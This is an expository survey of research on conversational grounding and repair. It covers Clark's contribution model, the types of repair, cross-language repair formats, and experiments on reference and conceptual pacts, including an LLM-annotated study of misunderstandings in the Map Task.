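Instalments also nest smaller contributions inside the presentation phase. In another of Clark and Schaefer's examples, someone dictates a bank's address over the telephone in six parts and waits for a response to each. When the partner says "sorry" after "nine to thirteen", the speaker repeats the numbers more slowly. Each part is a small contribution that the partner accepts separately, and all six together present one answer, which the partner accepts at the end with "thanks very much".

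### How the medium changes the method

Clark and Brennan also compare media by eight properties, which they call constraints on grounding. Face-to-face conversation has six of them, and email has the other two.

| Constraint | Meaning | Face to face | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both people are in the same surroundings | Yes | No |
| Visibility | They can see each other | Yes | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | No |
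| Cotemporality | The listener receives an utterance at about the time it is produced | Yes | No |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | No |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order, with no unrelated messages in between | Yes | No |
| Reviewability | The listener can go back to an earlier message | No | Yes |
| Revisability | The speaker can revise a message privately before sending it | No | Yes |

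These properties affect eleven demands on the speaker and listener. The speaker has to formulate and produce an utterance, and the listener has to receive and understand it. They share the burdens of starting a conversation, delay, imprecise timing, changing speakers, showing each other things, mistakes and repairs.

In face-to-face conversation, people may take a long pause to mean that the speaker has finished or dropped out, so speakers start before they have a perfect sentence. Mistakes are forgivable in spontaneous speech, and either person can correct them within seconds. An email writer can spend an hour on a sentence without the recipient noticing, but the recipient has less reason to excuse an error that the writer had time to remove. If the recipient misunderstands, the correction may take another message each way. Taking turns by email is nearly as much trouble as starting a new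 exchange, so people try to do more in each message.

Email also removes most of the evidence a speaker gets from a listener's face and voice. If Barbara does not reply, Alan cannot tell whether the message reached her, whether she has read it, or whether she read it and did not understand. In Clark and Brennan's model, he does not know which of the four states she is in. If he can get a read receipt, he can infer that she has probably opened the message, but not whether she has read or understood it.

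Cohen's pump study compared instructors who spoke by telephone with instructors who typed on a keyboard while their partner read the text on a screen. Cohen found that telephone instructors would mention "a little plastic blue cap", wait for a "yep", and then say where it went, while keyboard instructors put the description and the instruction into a single turn. Clark and Brennan later attributed this difference to the greater effort of producing words and changing speakers on a keyboard. They also expected more misunderstandings at the keyboard, and more work in repairing them. They did not measure these kinds of effort separately.

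A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. Questioners in the London-Lund corpus followed an answer with a remark such as "m" 36 percent of the time face to face and 50 percent of the time on the telephone, where the other person can't see a nod.

Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* reports much larger differences. In spoken dialogues about solving transport problems, over 93 percent of substantive turns drew some grounding response from the partner. When people solved a mystery in a text-based virtual world with a shared whiteboard, only 41 percent of their communications did. The tasks differed as well as the media, so the gap can't all be attributed to the medium. Traum suggests that part of it may arise because writing on a whiteboard stays visible to both people, which is plausible, since they can then treat it much like the candle on the table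 between Ann and Bob.

People also choose a medium to suit their purpose. Clark and Brennan cite a study of working groups that preferred to meet in person to negotiate and reach consensus, but used email for schedules, task assignments and progress reports. They suggest that people want a record of a schedule, and want others to see their reactions when they negotiate.

### Traum's objections

Traum admired the contribution model but found it hard to use when developing dialogue systems. In *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, he asks when a contribution is finished. Suppose Barbara's "no" accepts Alan's question only if Alan accepts the "no". Then his acceptance needs accepting too, and the question is never quite settled. If instead some acceptances need no acceptance, Clark and Schaefer should specify which. The strength of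 evidence principle does not solve this, because the required evidence must eventually reach zero. Traum sees no way to distinguish a signal that needs almost no evidence from one that needs none.

The grounding criterion offers a partial answer. Traum cites a proof by Halpern and Moses that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief when messages may get lost, so speakers could never satisfy a model that required final settlement. Under the criterion, Alan and Barbara only need to be confident enough to keep talking about cars. Either can reopen the matter later, so a finished contribution is only provisionally finished.

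Traum also doubts the ranking of evidence. Someone can repeat a sentence word for word without understanding it, so a demonstration should usually count for more than a display. He is right if the aim is to reach state 3. But people who call directory enquiries mainly need to have heard the number correctly, and a paraphrase would not help with that. Clark and Schaefer offered only a rough order, and it probably makes more sense to ask which state each kind of evidence supports. Repetition is strong evidence of state 2, and a good paraphrase is strong evidence of state 3.

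Traum's objection to treating the next turn as evidence is more serious. Suppose Bob murmurs "uh huh" during a long story and Ann continues. According to the model, she has accepted his "uh huh" by continuing, but she would have continued anyway if she had not heard it. Traum proposes a test. Ann says a, Bob says b, and Ann then says c. If c makes sense after b but would not have made sense after a alone, it is strong evidence that Ann understood b. If c would have fitted equally well without b, it is weak evidence at best. Barbara's "no" passes this test, since it would be bizarre if Alan had asked nothing, but Ann's continuation of her story fails it.

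Clark and Schaefer had already used a similar idea to explain why answers are such good evidence, and they required the next contribution to be relevant. Traum's test makes that requirement more exact, and they could adopt it with few drawbacks. An unheard "uh huh" rarely matters much if Ann has other signs that Bob is following.

The hardest problem for a machine is that the phases become clear only afterwards. Traum imagines someone giving instructions about freight trains: "Move the boxcar to Corning", and then "and load it with oranges". The two instructions form a single presentation if the partner says "ok" only at the end, but two contributions if the partner also says "ok" after the first. A system that has heard only the first instruction cannot tell from the words which it will be, so it cannot base its next action on whether the presentation phase is over.

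Clark and Schaefer would accept the description. They write that participants build contribution trees piece by piece and often revise them, and that a finished tree cannot show this. They could add that by saying "ok", the partner helps to end the first contribution at that point, rather than discovering where it ends. The partner can do this without knowing whether the speaker has more to say, because the "ok" only has to convey that everything so far is clear.

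This defends the model as an account of conversation, and Traum grants that Clark and Schaefer never intended it as a design for machines. But a machine still needs a rule for when to say "ok", and Clark and Schaefer do not supply one. Traum instead labelled each utterance by what it does for shared understanding, so that a system could update its record during the conversation. Cahn and Brennan (1999), in *A Psychological Model of Grounding and Repair in Dialog*, stayed closer to Clark and Schaefer's model. They formalised contributions so that a computer could build the structure turn by turn, as an approximation of what one participant might have in mind about the dialogue so far.

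## How do people notice and repair misunderstandings?

When Barbara asked "have a car?", she started a repair, and Alan completed it by saying "yeah". Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) treat these as separate steps in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, because different people can take them. They call the words that need attention the trouble source. They worked from a large collection of recorded everyday conversations.

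Conversation analysts prefer "repair" to "correction" because people often fix things that are not mistakes. A speaker may search for a forgotten name, or replace "the bell" with "the doorbell". Real mistakes often go uncorrected. When an Avon saleswoman calls a perfume "the newest fragrances", her customer just says "uh huh".

Either person can start a repair and either can complete it, which gives four types:

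| Who starts it | Who completes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | A speaker mentions people who were gone "this year I mean this quarter" |
| Listener | Speaker | Dan says that Al is here today. Roger asks, "He is?" and Dan replies, "Well he was" |
| Speaker | Listener | A speaker can't think of a Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan Watts" |
| Listener | Listener | A speaker says that a group was "just playing around" in the gym, and the listener says "fooling around" |

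A repair can also fail. Roger asks Ken what he thinks, Ken says "Hm?", and Roger says "Forget it."

People nearly always start a repair within three turns, counting the one that contains the trouble. Schegloff and colleagues show that the same kind of trouble, such as a wrong word, can come up for repair at any of four points:

| Where the repair starts | Who starts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the same turn | Speaker | "what are you so ha- er, unhappy about" |
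| Just after the turn could have ended | Speaker | "they won't feel obligated to sell", then "to buy" |
| In the next turn | Listener | A speaker complains of being stopped "from selling cigarettes". The listener asks, "From selling cigarettes?" and the speaker says, "From buying cigarettes" |
| In the third turn | Speaker | Hannah says that someone will make "his own paintings", Bea says "Mm hm", and Hannah adds, "I mean his own frames" |

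### Why speakers mostly repair themselves

Schegloff and colleagues report, without giving counts, that speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them. This is partly because speakers get the first two opportunities to make a repair and usually finish it before anyone else has a turn.

Listeners hold back before questioning a speaker's mistake. In a game of water tag, a boy called Steven counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan waits until he reaches ten before she asks, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" Adults often wait slightly longer than they need to, and speakers sometimes use the extra time to correct themselves.

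When listeners do step in, they usually just point to the problem. For example, Ken says that somebody likes "that waiter over there". Al asks, "Wait-er?", and Ken replies, "Waitress, sorry". Al tells him that's better, so Al evidently knew the right word already.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed that speakers correct themselves because a listener's correction usually takes an extra turn. This explains repairs within a turn better than it explains Al's case, since he could have said "waitress" himself just as quickly. Schegloff and colleagues argue instead that a listener who understands well enough to correct the speaker also understands well enough to reply, and so should normally just reply. This would explain why the corrections that listeners do make often sound unsure ("Quail, I think") and why speakers tend to hear confident ones as disagreement. Parents with young children seem to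 be an exception, as when Naomi's father replied "gloves", but Schegloff and colleagues base this exception on passing observation and a limited amount of recorded talk.

Listeners can be more or less precise about what they have missed. Schegloff and colleagues rank five formats from weakest to strongest:

1. "Huh?" or "What?"
2. A question word such as "Who?" or "Where?"
3. Part of the speaker's turn with a question word, as in "All the what?"
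4. Part of the speaker's turn alone, as in "One ten?"
5. "You mean" followed by a possible interpretation.

If one way of asking for clarification doesn't solve the problem, people tend to try a more specific one. For example, when a speaker mentions a cousin who teaches somewhere, the listener asks "Where?", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?"

### Twelve languages, three formats

All these examples are in English. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) tested whether speakers of other languages do the same. They filmed informal conversations between family and friends in twelve languages from eight language families, including Lao, Russian, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of talk, they found 2,053 cases of a listener starting a repair, or about one every 1.4 minutes. They did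 not count cases where speakers fixed their own words unprompted. If Schegloff and colleagues are right that those are more common, people repair their talk much more often than once every 1.4 minutes.

Three formats made up an average of 92 percent of the cases in each language:

| Format | What the listener does | Example | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | Signals a problem without saying where it is | "Huh?" | 3.7 |
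| Restricted request | Asks about one part of what the speaker said | "Who?" | 10.4 |
| Restricted offer | Suggests what the speaker said and asks for confirmation | "She had a boy?" | 13.0 |

"Huh?" is the easiest for the listener to say, but the speaker may then have to repeat everything. If the listener asks "Who?", the speaker only has to give a name, and if the listener guesses correctly, the speaker only has to say "yeah".

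Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that people choose the most specific format they can. If so, open requests should be most common when the listener has had little chance to catch anything. They estimated that a listener had a 39 percent chance of using an open request in ordinary conditions. This rose to 78 percent with noise, and to 76 percent when people talked over each other or the listener was busy with something else. It fell to 17 percent when the listener was asking again after an open request. These conditions had the same effects in all twelve languages.

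The researchers could not observe how much each listener had understood, so they inferred it from the circumstances. Some people who said "huh?" in a quiet room could perhaps have asked something more precise. The evidence therefore supports a strong tendency to ask as precise a question as possible, but does not establish that people always do so.

Dingemanse and colleagues see some altruism in this, because a listener who asks a specific question takes on work the speaker would otherwise do. But the listener also gets a quicker answer. Whatever the listener's motive, the results fit Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's principle of least collaborative effort. On average, the request and the answer together were about as long as the turn they repaired.

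### When the reply reveals the misunderstanding

Listeners who know something is wrong can say "huh?", but a listener who has confidently misunderstood has no reason to ask, and the speaker may find out only from the reply. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, calls the speaker's correction after such a reply third-position repair. In one of his examples, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He says "Most of 'em" and starts pointing them out. She says, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." He says "Oh!" and answers the question again.

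Her question is in first position. His answer, in second position, shows her that he thought she was asking about shelters, and she corrects him in third position. The speaker in the London-Lund corpus who said, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market" did the same.

Schegloff finds up to four parts in these repairs, usually in this order:

1. The speaker signals a repair, most often with "No".
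2. If the listener has taken the original remark as a complaint and apologised or made an excuse, the speaker accepts this ("that's okay").
3. The speaker rejects the listener's interpretation ("I don't mean on the shelters").
4. The speaker restates or explains what they meant ("I mean on the roads").

Hannah's change from "paintings" to "frames" also came in the third turn, but Bea's "Mm hm" had not revealed any misunderstanding. Hannah had noticed her own slip. Schegloff calls this third-turn repair to distinguish it from third-position repair, which follows a reply that reveals a misunderstanding and can come later than the third turn. For example, a fire dispatcher asks a caller for the house number, and the caller says "No phone". The dispatcher says "Sir?", the caller repeats that there is no phone, and the dispatcher then says, "No I mean the uh house number".

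Sometimes the listener discovers the mistake one step later, in fourth position. Colonel Lehroff, the director of civil defence, telephones the manager of a truck yard, greets him as "Phil" and asks whether he has had any requests for trucks. But he is speaking to the manager's son, who is also called Phil and thinks the call is for him until he hears the question. The son then says, "Oh you want my daddy."

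Schegloff found only a handful of fourth-position repairs. Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* describes an even rarer case, in which a speaker dealt with the trouble after all these opportunities had passed. Schegloff thinks late repairs are scarce because earlier ones catch nearly every misunderstanding. Earlier repairs certainly catch many, but late repairs would be just as scarce if many misunderstandings never came to light. Researchers cannot easily settle this from recordings of ordinary conversation, because they mostly identify misunderstandings from the participants' own repairs.

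### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

To study the others, researchers need a definition that doesn't depend on anyone noticing. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, offers one. If M is the meaning the speaker intended and M̂ is the meaning the listener arrived at, there is a misunderstanding when

d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

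Here d measures how far apart the two meanings are, and τ is the point at which the difference would change what the listener does, concludes or commits to. Someone detects a misunderstanding when the conversation so far makes the probability that there is one at least γ, a separate threshold. A serious misunderstanding can therefore go undetected, though a large one may be easier to catch because it is more likely to produce an odd reply. Abbaschian does not put numbers on any of these quantities, so the formulas clarify the concepts but don't yet measure anything.

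Abbaschian also reviews nine fields, from linguistics to engineering, and sorts their explanations of misunderstanding into eleven mechanisms at eight points in communication:

| Point | What goes wrong | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a meaning | The speaker has not settled what they mean | Creates a misunderstanding |
| Estimating what is shared | Someone overestimates common ground, or ignores what they know of the other's viewpoint | Creates one |
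| Choosing words | The words have two readings, and the listener picks the wrong one | Creates one |
| Using a medium | The medium removes, delays or alters information | Worsens one |
| Settling referents and assumptions | The two people link a phrase to different things, or the speaker takes for granted something the listener doesn't believe | Creates one |
| Interpreting | The listener misses what the speaker implied, or mistakes one kind of act for another, such as a refusal for a request | Creates one |
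| Judging the speaker | The listener blames an unclear message on the speaker's character or motives | Worsens one |
| Repairing | Nobody checks, clarifies or corrects | Leaves one undetected or unresolved |

Maya and Tom's two blue cups belong in the fifth row. The classification is a useful checklist, but its reliability is unknown because no one has yet tested whether independent coders would classify the same cases in the same way. Abbaschian assigned the effects on theoretical grounds and tried the scheme on nine cases, five of them invented.

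### Two meadows on one map

Researchers can look for hidden misunderstandings in the HCRC Map Task, a collection of 128 recorded dialogues. In each dialogue, one person, the giver, describes a route on a map so that the other, the follower, can draw it on a similar map. They cannot see each other's maps, and about half of the 267 landmarks differ between the giver's and follower's maps. Because researchers can see both maps, they have more evidence of what each person meant than the dialogue alone provides.

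In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) used the language model GPT-5 to judge which landmark the speaker meant, and which one the listener thought the speaker meant, for 13,077 expressions that referred to landmarks. They counted an expression as misunderstood if the two landmarks differed. This initially gave 924 misunderstandings, but most arose because the maps had different names for the same landmark, such as "old mill" and "mill wheel". Once Li and colleagues treated these as one landmark, 239 misunderstandings remained, or 1.82 percent of the expressions. The speaker and listener agreed on the landmark for 72.1 percent. For the other 26.0 percent, the listener had not identified a landmark, or the speaker was only asking whether it existed.

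The rate depended heavily on how the maps differed:

| Landmark | Expressions | Misunderstood | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice on the giver's map, once on the follower's | 956 | 115 | 12.0% |
| On one map only | 2,878 | 93 | 3.2% |
| On both maps under different names | 914 | 13 | 1.4% |
| The same on both maps | 8,333 | 18 | 0.2% |

A follower whose map has no landmark of that name can say so, but a follower who has exactly one will probably assume it is the one the giver means. The map designers made this mistake more likely by placing the giver's extra copy of the landmark nearer the route than the copy on both maps.

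In one dialogue, the giver has two landmarks called "vast meadow" and the follower has only the upper one. The giver mentions a meadow, meaning the lower one. The follower asks, "a vast meadow?" and the giver confirms, "a vast meadow", but they have different meadows in mind. The follower then adds that theirs is "up just below the blacksmiths and carpenters", and according to GPT-5's annotation the giver switches to the upper meadow too. More than twenty utterances later, the giver returns to the lower meadow, and the follower can't find it.

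These counts are approximate. One of the researchers checked 504 expressions by hand and found at least one error in GPT-5's annotation of 28 of them (5.6 percent), three times the overall rate of misunderstanding. Most of the errors concerned other questions, such as whether the listener had identified any landmark at all. Random errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 12.0 and 0.2 percent. But Li and colleagues had told GPT-5 that some landmarks appeared twice on one map, which might have made it more likely to label those cases as misunderstandings.

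GPT-5 also missed a serious misunderstanding in another dialogue, where the giver mistook the finish for the start and the two people misunderstood each other for nearly half the conversation. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 missed it partly because it was given both maps and so overestimated how much each person knew. The true number may therefore be higher than 239. The total also includes misunderstandings that the participants later cleared up, and Li and colleagues do not report how many the participants never noticed.

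### What repair can and cannot catch

The follower and the giver both said "a vast meadow". Clark and Schaefer rank such repetition as the strongest evidence of understanding, but it failed here because the phrase fitted both meadows. The location helped because it matched only one of them. In general, a reply can expose a misunderstanding only if it would be wrong or odd under one of the two interpretations.

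A misunderstanding can go unnoticed when the next reply makes sense under either interpretation. In one of Abbaschian's invented examples, someone turns down an invitation by saying, "I've got a class at noon", but the person who invited them thinks the invitation is still open. If the inviter then changes the subject, neither will find out until the invited person fails to turn up.

Abbaschian, drawing on an earlier linguistic analysis, describes a misunderstanding that went unrepaired before the collision at Tenerife airport on 27 March 1977. The crew of a departing aircraft radioed that they were "now at takeoff", meaning they had begun their takeoff run. The controller understood that they were waiting at the takeoff position. Fog hid the aircraft, and later messages did not make clear which meaning the controller had understood. The aircraft hit another on the runway, and 583 people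 died.

Repair also depends on people being willing to ask and available to answer. Someone who notices a problem may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, and online the person who could explain may have left. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) found that Reddit users often started repairs that nobody completed. In the Map Task, Li and colleagues counted 1,665 cases in which a pair referred to a landmark one or more times in a dialogue. In 331 of them, the pair never came to agree on the landmark, but this may not have mattered much, since they could often navigate by another one.

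People can catch more misunderstandings by asking a question whose answer depends on which interpretation is right. If Tom repeats "the blue cup?", Maya will say yes whichever blue cup she means, but if he asks "The one by the sink?", she will say no if she means a different one.

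## What do experiments on human conversation show?

If Tom misunderstands which blue cup Maya wants, he will wrap the wrong one. Psychologists use similar tasks to study grounding in the laboratory. They give one person information that another needs for a simple job, record their conversation, and check whether the second person did the job correctly.

### Twelve figures, six times over

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs seated eight pairs of students with an opaque screen between the partners. Both partners had the same twelve cards, each showing a tangram, a black figure made from seven simple shapes that might suggest a person or an animal. One student, the director, had his cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they needed. Each pair did the task six times, with a new order each time. The error rate was only 2 percent.

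One director described the same figure like this:

| Trial | Director's description |
|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" |
| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms?" |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" |
| 4 to 6 | "the ice skater" |

On the second trial he changed "a person" to "the person", because they had already talked about this figure. He also ended with a rising pitch, which gave the matcher a chance to say if she didn't recognise the figure. From the fourth trial he just used a name.

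Across all the pairs, directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure on the first trial, and 8 words and about one turn on the sixth. The ice skater was unusual in taking only one turn from the start. More often the matcher needed help, as when a director called a figure "the rabbit" and the matcher answered only with a drawn-out "uh". The director added that it was asleep and seemed to have its head pointing down, and the matcher said "okay". Matchers asked for more description on 36 percent of placements in the first trial and 3 percent in the last. Simple exchanges, in which the director identified the figure and the matcher accepted at once, rose from 18 to 84 percent.

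The psychologist David Olson proposed in 1970 that speakers choose a description just sufficient to distinguish a thing from the alternatives. The twelve figures were the same on every trial, so his theory doesn't explain why "the ice skater" replaced the longer description. It does predict that descriptions should get shorter within a trial, since fewer cards remain to be placed. They shortened by 4.6 words per position on the first trial but by only 0.4 on the sixth, although the cards were running out just as quickly. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that the pairs were by then relying on descriptions they had already accepted. Part of the difference may be because a director who is down to "the ice skater" has few words left to cut.

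Directors might also have become briefer simply through practice. In an experiment that Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer published in 1966, some speakers described figures to a partner who responded with remarks such as "uh-huh" and "which one?", while others spoke into a tape recorder for future partners. Clark and Bangerter (2004) report in *Changing Ideas about Reference* that the average description fell from ten words to two when a partner responded, and did not shorten at all with the tape recorder. Catchpole (2006), describing the same experiment in *Interaction in dialogue*, reports that descriptions shortened in both conditions, but most clearly with a responsive partner. On either account, practice cannot explain the whole effect, because the speakers using the tape recorder got practice too.

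### People who only listen

In 1989, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested whether matchers learn what phrases like "the ice skater" mean just by hearing the director's descriptions, in which case anyone else who hears them should learn equally well. They had people overhear pairs talking about tangrams. The overhearers heard every word but identified the figures less accurately than the matchers did. Those who had listened from early in the conversation did better than those who joined later.

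Clark and Bangerter mention a figure from this study that various people called "the rice bag", "the whale", "the complacent one" and "the stretched-out stop sign". Latecomers who hear a pair say "the complacent one" have difficulty because they missed the discussion that would make sense of it.

But the overhearers who missed nothing also did worse than the matchers. Clark argues that this is because the director and matcher go on to the next figure as soon as the matcher has understood. An overhearer might need one more sentence, but the director doesn't know this and the overhearer can't ask. The director and matcher need to meet the grounding criterion only for themselves.

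The matchers may also have listened more carefully because the director was talking to them. Catchpole proposes separating these explanations by comparing people who are addressed in a monologue with people who overhear it. Since neither group can respond, if the addressees still did better, some of the advantage would come from being addressed rather than from responding.

Jean Fox Tree nevertheless found in 1999 that overhearers identified abstract shapes better from dialogues than from monologues. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* reports that a follow-up study attributed the benefit to the number of perspectives offered. One partner may call a figure a chicken while the other calls it an ice skater, and an overhearer who can't see the chicken may still see the ice skater.

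### Watching the listener build

The tangram pairs could not see each other's cards, so the directors depended on what the matchers said. In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, Clark and Krych (2004) examined what happens when a speaker can also watch the listener work. A director with a Lego model told a builder how to copy it. Each of the ten models had six to eight large blocks and did not resemble any familiar object.

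In 14 pairs, the director could see the builder's blocks and hands. In another 14, a low barrier hid them. Ten more directors recorded their instructions alone, and ten builders later worked from the recordings. These directors could study the model as long as they liked before speaking, and the builders could stop and rewind the tape.

| Condition | Average building time per model | Models with an error |
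|---|---|---|
| Talking, blocks visible to the director | 90 seconds | 4% |
| Talking, blocks hidden from the director | 183 or 194 seconds | 5% |
| Recorded instructions | 245 seconds | 39% |

(Clark and Krych give two averages for the hidden condition, in different comparisons.)

The table shows that pairs who could talk made few mistakes even when the director could not see the blocks, so conversation was enough for accuracy. Seeing the blocks mostly saved time and words. The two partners together used 213 words per model when the director could see the blocks and 450 when the director could not.

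Two pairs who placed the same blue block show what partners had to say aloud when the blocks were hidden. David could not see what Ben was building, and they needed seven turns. Ben checked that he had the right yellow blocks by asking whether they were the ones nearest the green, and then mentioned that the green was still loose. Doris, who could see Betty's blocks, told her to take a short blue one, looked at the block she picked up, told her where to put it, looked again and went on to the next. Betty said nothing. For one block model that Clark and Krych analysed closely, pairs spent 21 percent of their time checking that blocks were in the right place when the blocks were hidden, and 5 percent when they were visible.

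Builders also used their hands to ask questions. Clark and Krych studied 16 video clips and found 332 moments when a builder moved their hands somewhere and held them still. In about 40 percent of these, the builder held a block just above where it might go, as if to ask, "Here?" In another 21 percent, the builder held up a block for the director to inspect. Directors often adjusted their sentences as they spoke. When one builder held a block over the wrong spot, the director added "but move it one notch", and was still giving the direction as the builder moved the block.

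The recorded instructions failed mainly because of the directors. One pair in this condition got all ten models wrong, and Clark and Krych gave the same recording to a second builder, who got nine wrong. The director had presumably thought the instructions were clear, and a question from a puzzled builder would have corrected that belief within seconds. Clark and Krych acknowledge that professional writers manage without such questions, but writers have training and time to revise.

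Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference in the Lego task, but it did in a task used by Hanna and Brennan (2007). Their matchers could see the director's face but not the director's objects. When the two sets of objects mirrored each other and a similar object was far from the target, matchers followed the director's gaze and found the target before the director had said enough to identify it. Seeing a partner's face probably helps more when it reveals something the listener can't work out more easily from the objects.

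### Keeping an agreed name

Once partners have settled on a description, they tend to keep it even when a shorter one would do. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark showed this in a 1996 study that Clark and Bangerter describe. Some pairs had a set of twelve pictures that included three shoes, so they called one, for example, "the dress shoe". Other pairs had a set in which that was the only shoe, and they called it "the shoe". After a few trials, the experimenters gave the first group a set with just one shoe. According to Olson's theory, these speakers should have switched to "the shoe" immediately, but most kept saying "the dress shoe". The more firmly a pair had established the longer name, the longer they kept it.

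Brennan and Clark call such an agreement a conceptual pact, which is temporary and holds between particular partners. They agree on how to think of a thing, and so what to call it. Speakers often begin with a hedge. One director in the tangram task first described a figure as a person standing on one leg with a tail, then said it "looks like an ice skater". After the matcher said "okay", the director dropped the hedge and called it "the ice skater" from then on. One pair never agreed, and the director had to refer to "your monk and my machine gun".

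When speakers in the shoe experiment got a new partner, they tended to stop using the longer name, "the dress shoe." Clark's explanation is that the name was part of their common ground with the old partner but not with the new one. If they had been using the name out of habit, they should have kept using it, since they were looking at the same shoe and had just used the same words.

*Global Similarities and Multifaceted Differences in the Production of Partner-Specific Referential Pacts* cites similar results with children. When four-year-olds talk to other children, they keep to the names they have agreed with each partner, and three-year-olds expect adults to do the same. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that pacts require explicit reasoning about beliefs, which many twelve-year-olds found too hard in the study that Clark and Marshall cited. Either small children can register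 what they share with someone without being able to reason about it in words, or something simpler than mutual belief produces the same behaviour.

### Objects the speaker cannot see

Experiments so far show that people adapt to their partners, but do not establish how. In *Discourse and Dialogue*, Brennan, Kuhlen and Charoy describe a continuing debate about how far people tailor their speech and understanding to a particular partner.

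In 2000, Boris Keysar and his colleagues challenged Clark's view of listeners, using objects that only the listener could see. Suppose a listener sees three candles and knows that the smallest is hidden from the speaker. He asks her to move "the small candle". If she considers only what they both see, she will go straight to the smaller of the two candles visible to him. If she starts from her own view, she will at least glance at the hidden one. Unlike the follower with one vast meadow on the map, she has all the information she needs to avoid the mistake.

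According to Barr et al. (2025) in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, the first studies to track listeners' eyes in this way suggested that listeners interpret words from their own point of view and may then use common ground to notice and correct mistakes. Later studies called this egocentric account into question, and Barr et al. still describe the role of common ground in moment-by-moment understanding as controversial.

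Listeners' considered answers seem to depend on what the speaker assumes they both know. In a 1983 experiment that Clark and Bangerter describe, a student showed people on the Stanford campus a photograph of President Ronald Reagan standing beside his budget director, David Stockman. When he asked some of them, "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80 percent answered "Reagan" and the rest asked which man he meant. When he asked others, "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", nobody said "Reagan", 20 percent named Stockman, and the rest asked for clarification. Everyone could identify both men, so they must have considered which one the student would expect them to know.

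Keysar can accept this result, because the people in the photograph experiment had time to correct a first thought. The egocentric account best explains quick glances and occasional wrong choices, while Clark's better explains the interpretations people settle on. The two are compatible if common ground takes effect late. *The positive side of a negative reference* reports a delay between processing the words and using common ground. *Processing Speaker-Specific Information in Two Stages During the Interpretation of Referential Precedents* divides listeners' use of information about the speaker into two stages.

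The method may also make listeners look more egocentric than they are. In many of these experiments, the speaker worked with the experimenters and followed a script. Speakers who can choose their own words give more detail when they know that the listener may have objects the speaker can't see. They might say "the small red candle by the edge", for example, in case there are other small candles. The scripted speakers in earlier experiments were less informative than listeners would have expected, and listeners made fewer errors as they got used to this. So some of the glances at hidden objects may show that the listener is relying on the speaker to be helpful, which is sensible in a conversation.

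Even so, Barr et al. find that a conflict between the two people's perspectives disrupts the inferences listeners make while an utterance is unfolding. An egocentric first guess is also riskier when nobody can correct it. Doris would have seen Betty reach for the wrong block and stopped her, but the builders who worked from recordings had no one watching them.

### Copying a partner's words

In 2004, Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed an account of dialogue that Catchpole describes as more mechanistic than Clark's, with more emphasis on apparently automatic processes such as priming. Hearing or saying a word makes it easier to use again. Two people in conversation will therefore come to use the same words, and to think of things in the same way, without having to work out what they both know. Pickering and Garrod call this alignment.

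Alignment easily explains why partners keep saying "the dress shoe". It also predicts that speakers will sometimes pick up a word from someone other than their partner, and they do. *Lexical alignment in triadic communication* reports an experiment in which directors worked with a matcher while a voice over headphones gave them instructions. Directors adopted many of the matcher's terms, but far fewer when the voice offered a different term. In those cases they often used the voice's term instead, although they were not talking to the voice. A speaker who was only keeping to a pact with the matcher should have ignored the voice's term. However, the voice was giving the instructions, so directors may have treated it as an authority on what to call things.

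Priming explains Krauss and Weinheimer's result less well. A partner's responses made speakers' descriptions of figures much shorter, even though speakers hear their own words just as often when talking to a tape recorder, and a partner who says "uh-huh" gives them no new words to copy. The responses gave speakers evidence that they had been understood, which they evidently used to decide how much they could leave out.

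People can also use shared knowledge to hide their meaning from others. In an example from Clark and Bangerter, June tells David, "You know who has just arrived", in front of people who don't know whom she means. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) say that the cases that have confirmed Clark's theory include partners who try to conceal what they are referring to from overhearers. To do this, speakers have to choose words that depend on something their partner knows and the overhearer does not, and they could not work out which words those are by automatic copying.

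People can also use the same words but mean different things, as with the two vast meadows on the map. Pickering and Garrod could reply that alignment only makes shared understanding likely, which is probably true most of the time. But a theory of grounding also has to cover what people do when alignment doesn't produce shared understanding.

### A partner as a reminder

William Horton and Richard Gerrig offered a third explanation. They accepted that people adapt to particular partners but attributed much of this to ordinary memory. Seeing Tom reminds Maya of things she has done and discussed with him. The names they have used come to mind easily, so she uses them. She doesn't need to keep a separate record of what she and Tom mutually believe.

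This explains the new-partner result in the shoe experiment without assuming that the speaker reasons about beliefs, since a new partner doesn't bring "the dress shoe" to mind as readily as the old one does. It would also explain why friends on the telephone can mention "Beth" or a recent party without apparent effort to work out whether the other will know which one they mean.

*The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* discusses a study by Stellmann and Brennan that tested the idea more strictly. Speakers described tangrams to one partner for four rounds, to a new partner for the next four, and then to the first partner again. They hedged when the new partner arrived, although they had already named the figures many times. With the new partner, a speaker might come to call a figure "the anchor". When the first partner came back in the ninth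 round, speakers went smoothly back to their original description, even though they had used the other one more recently.

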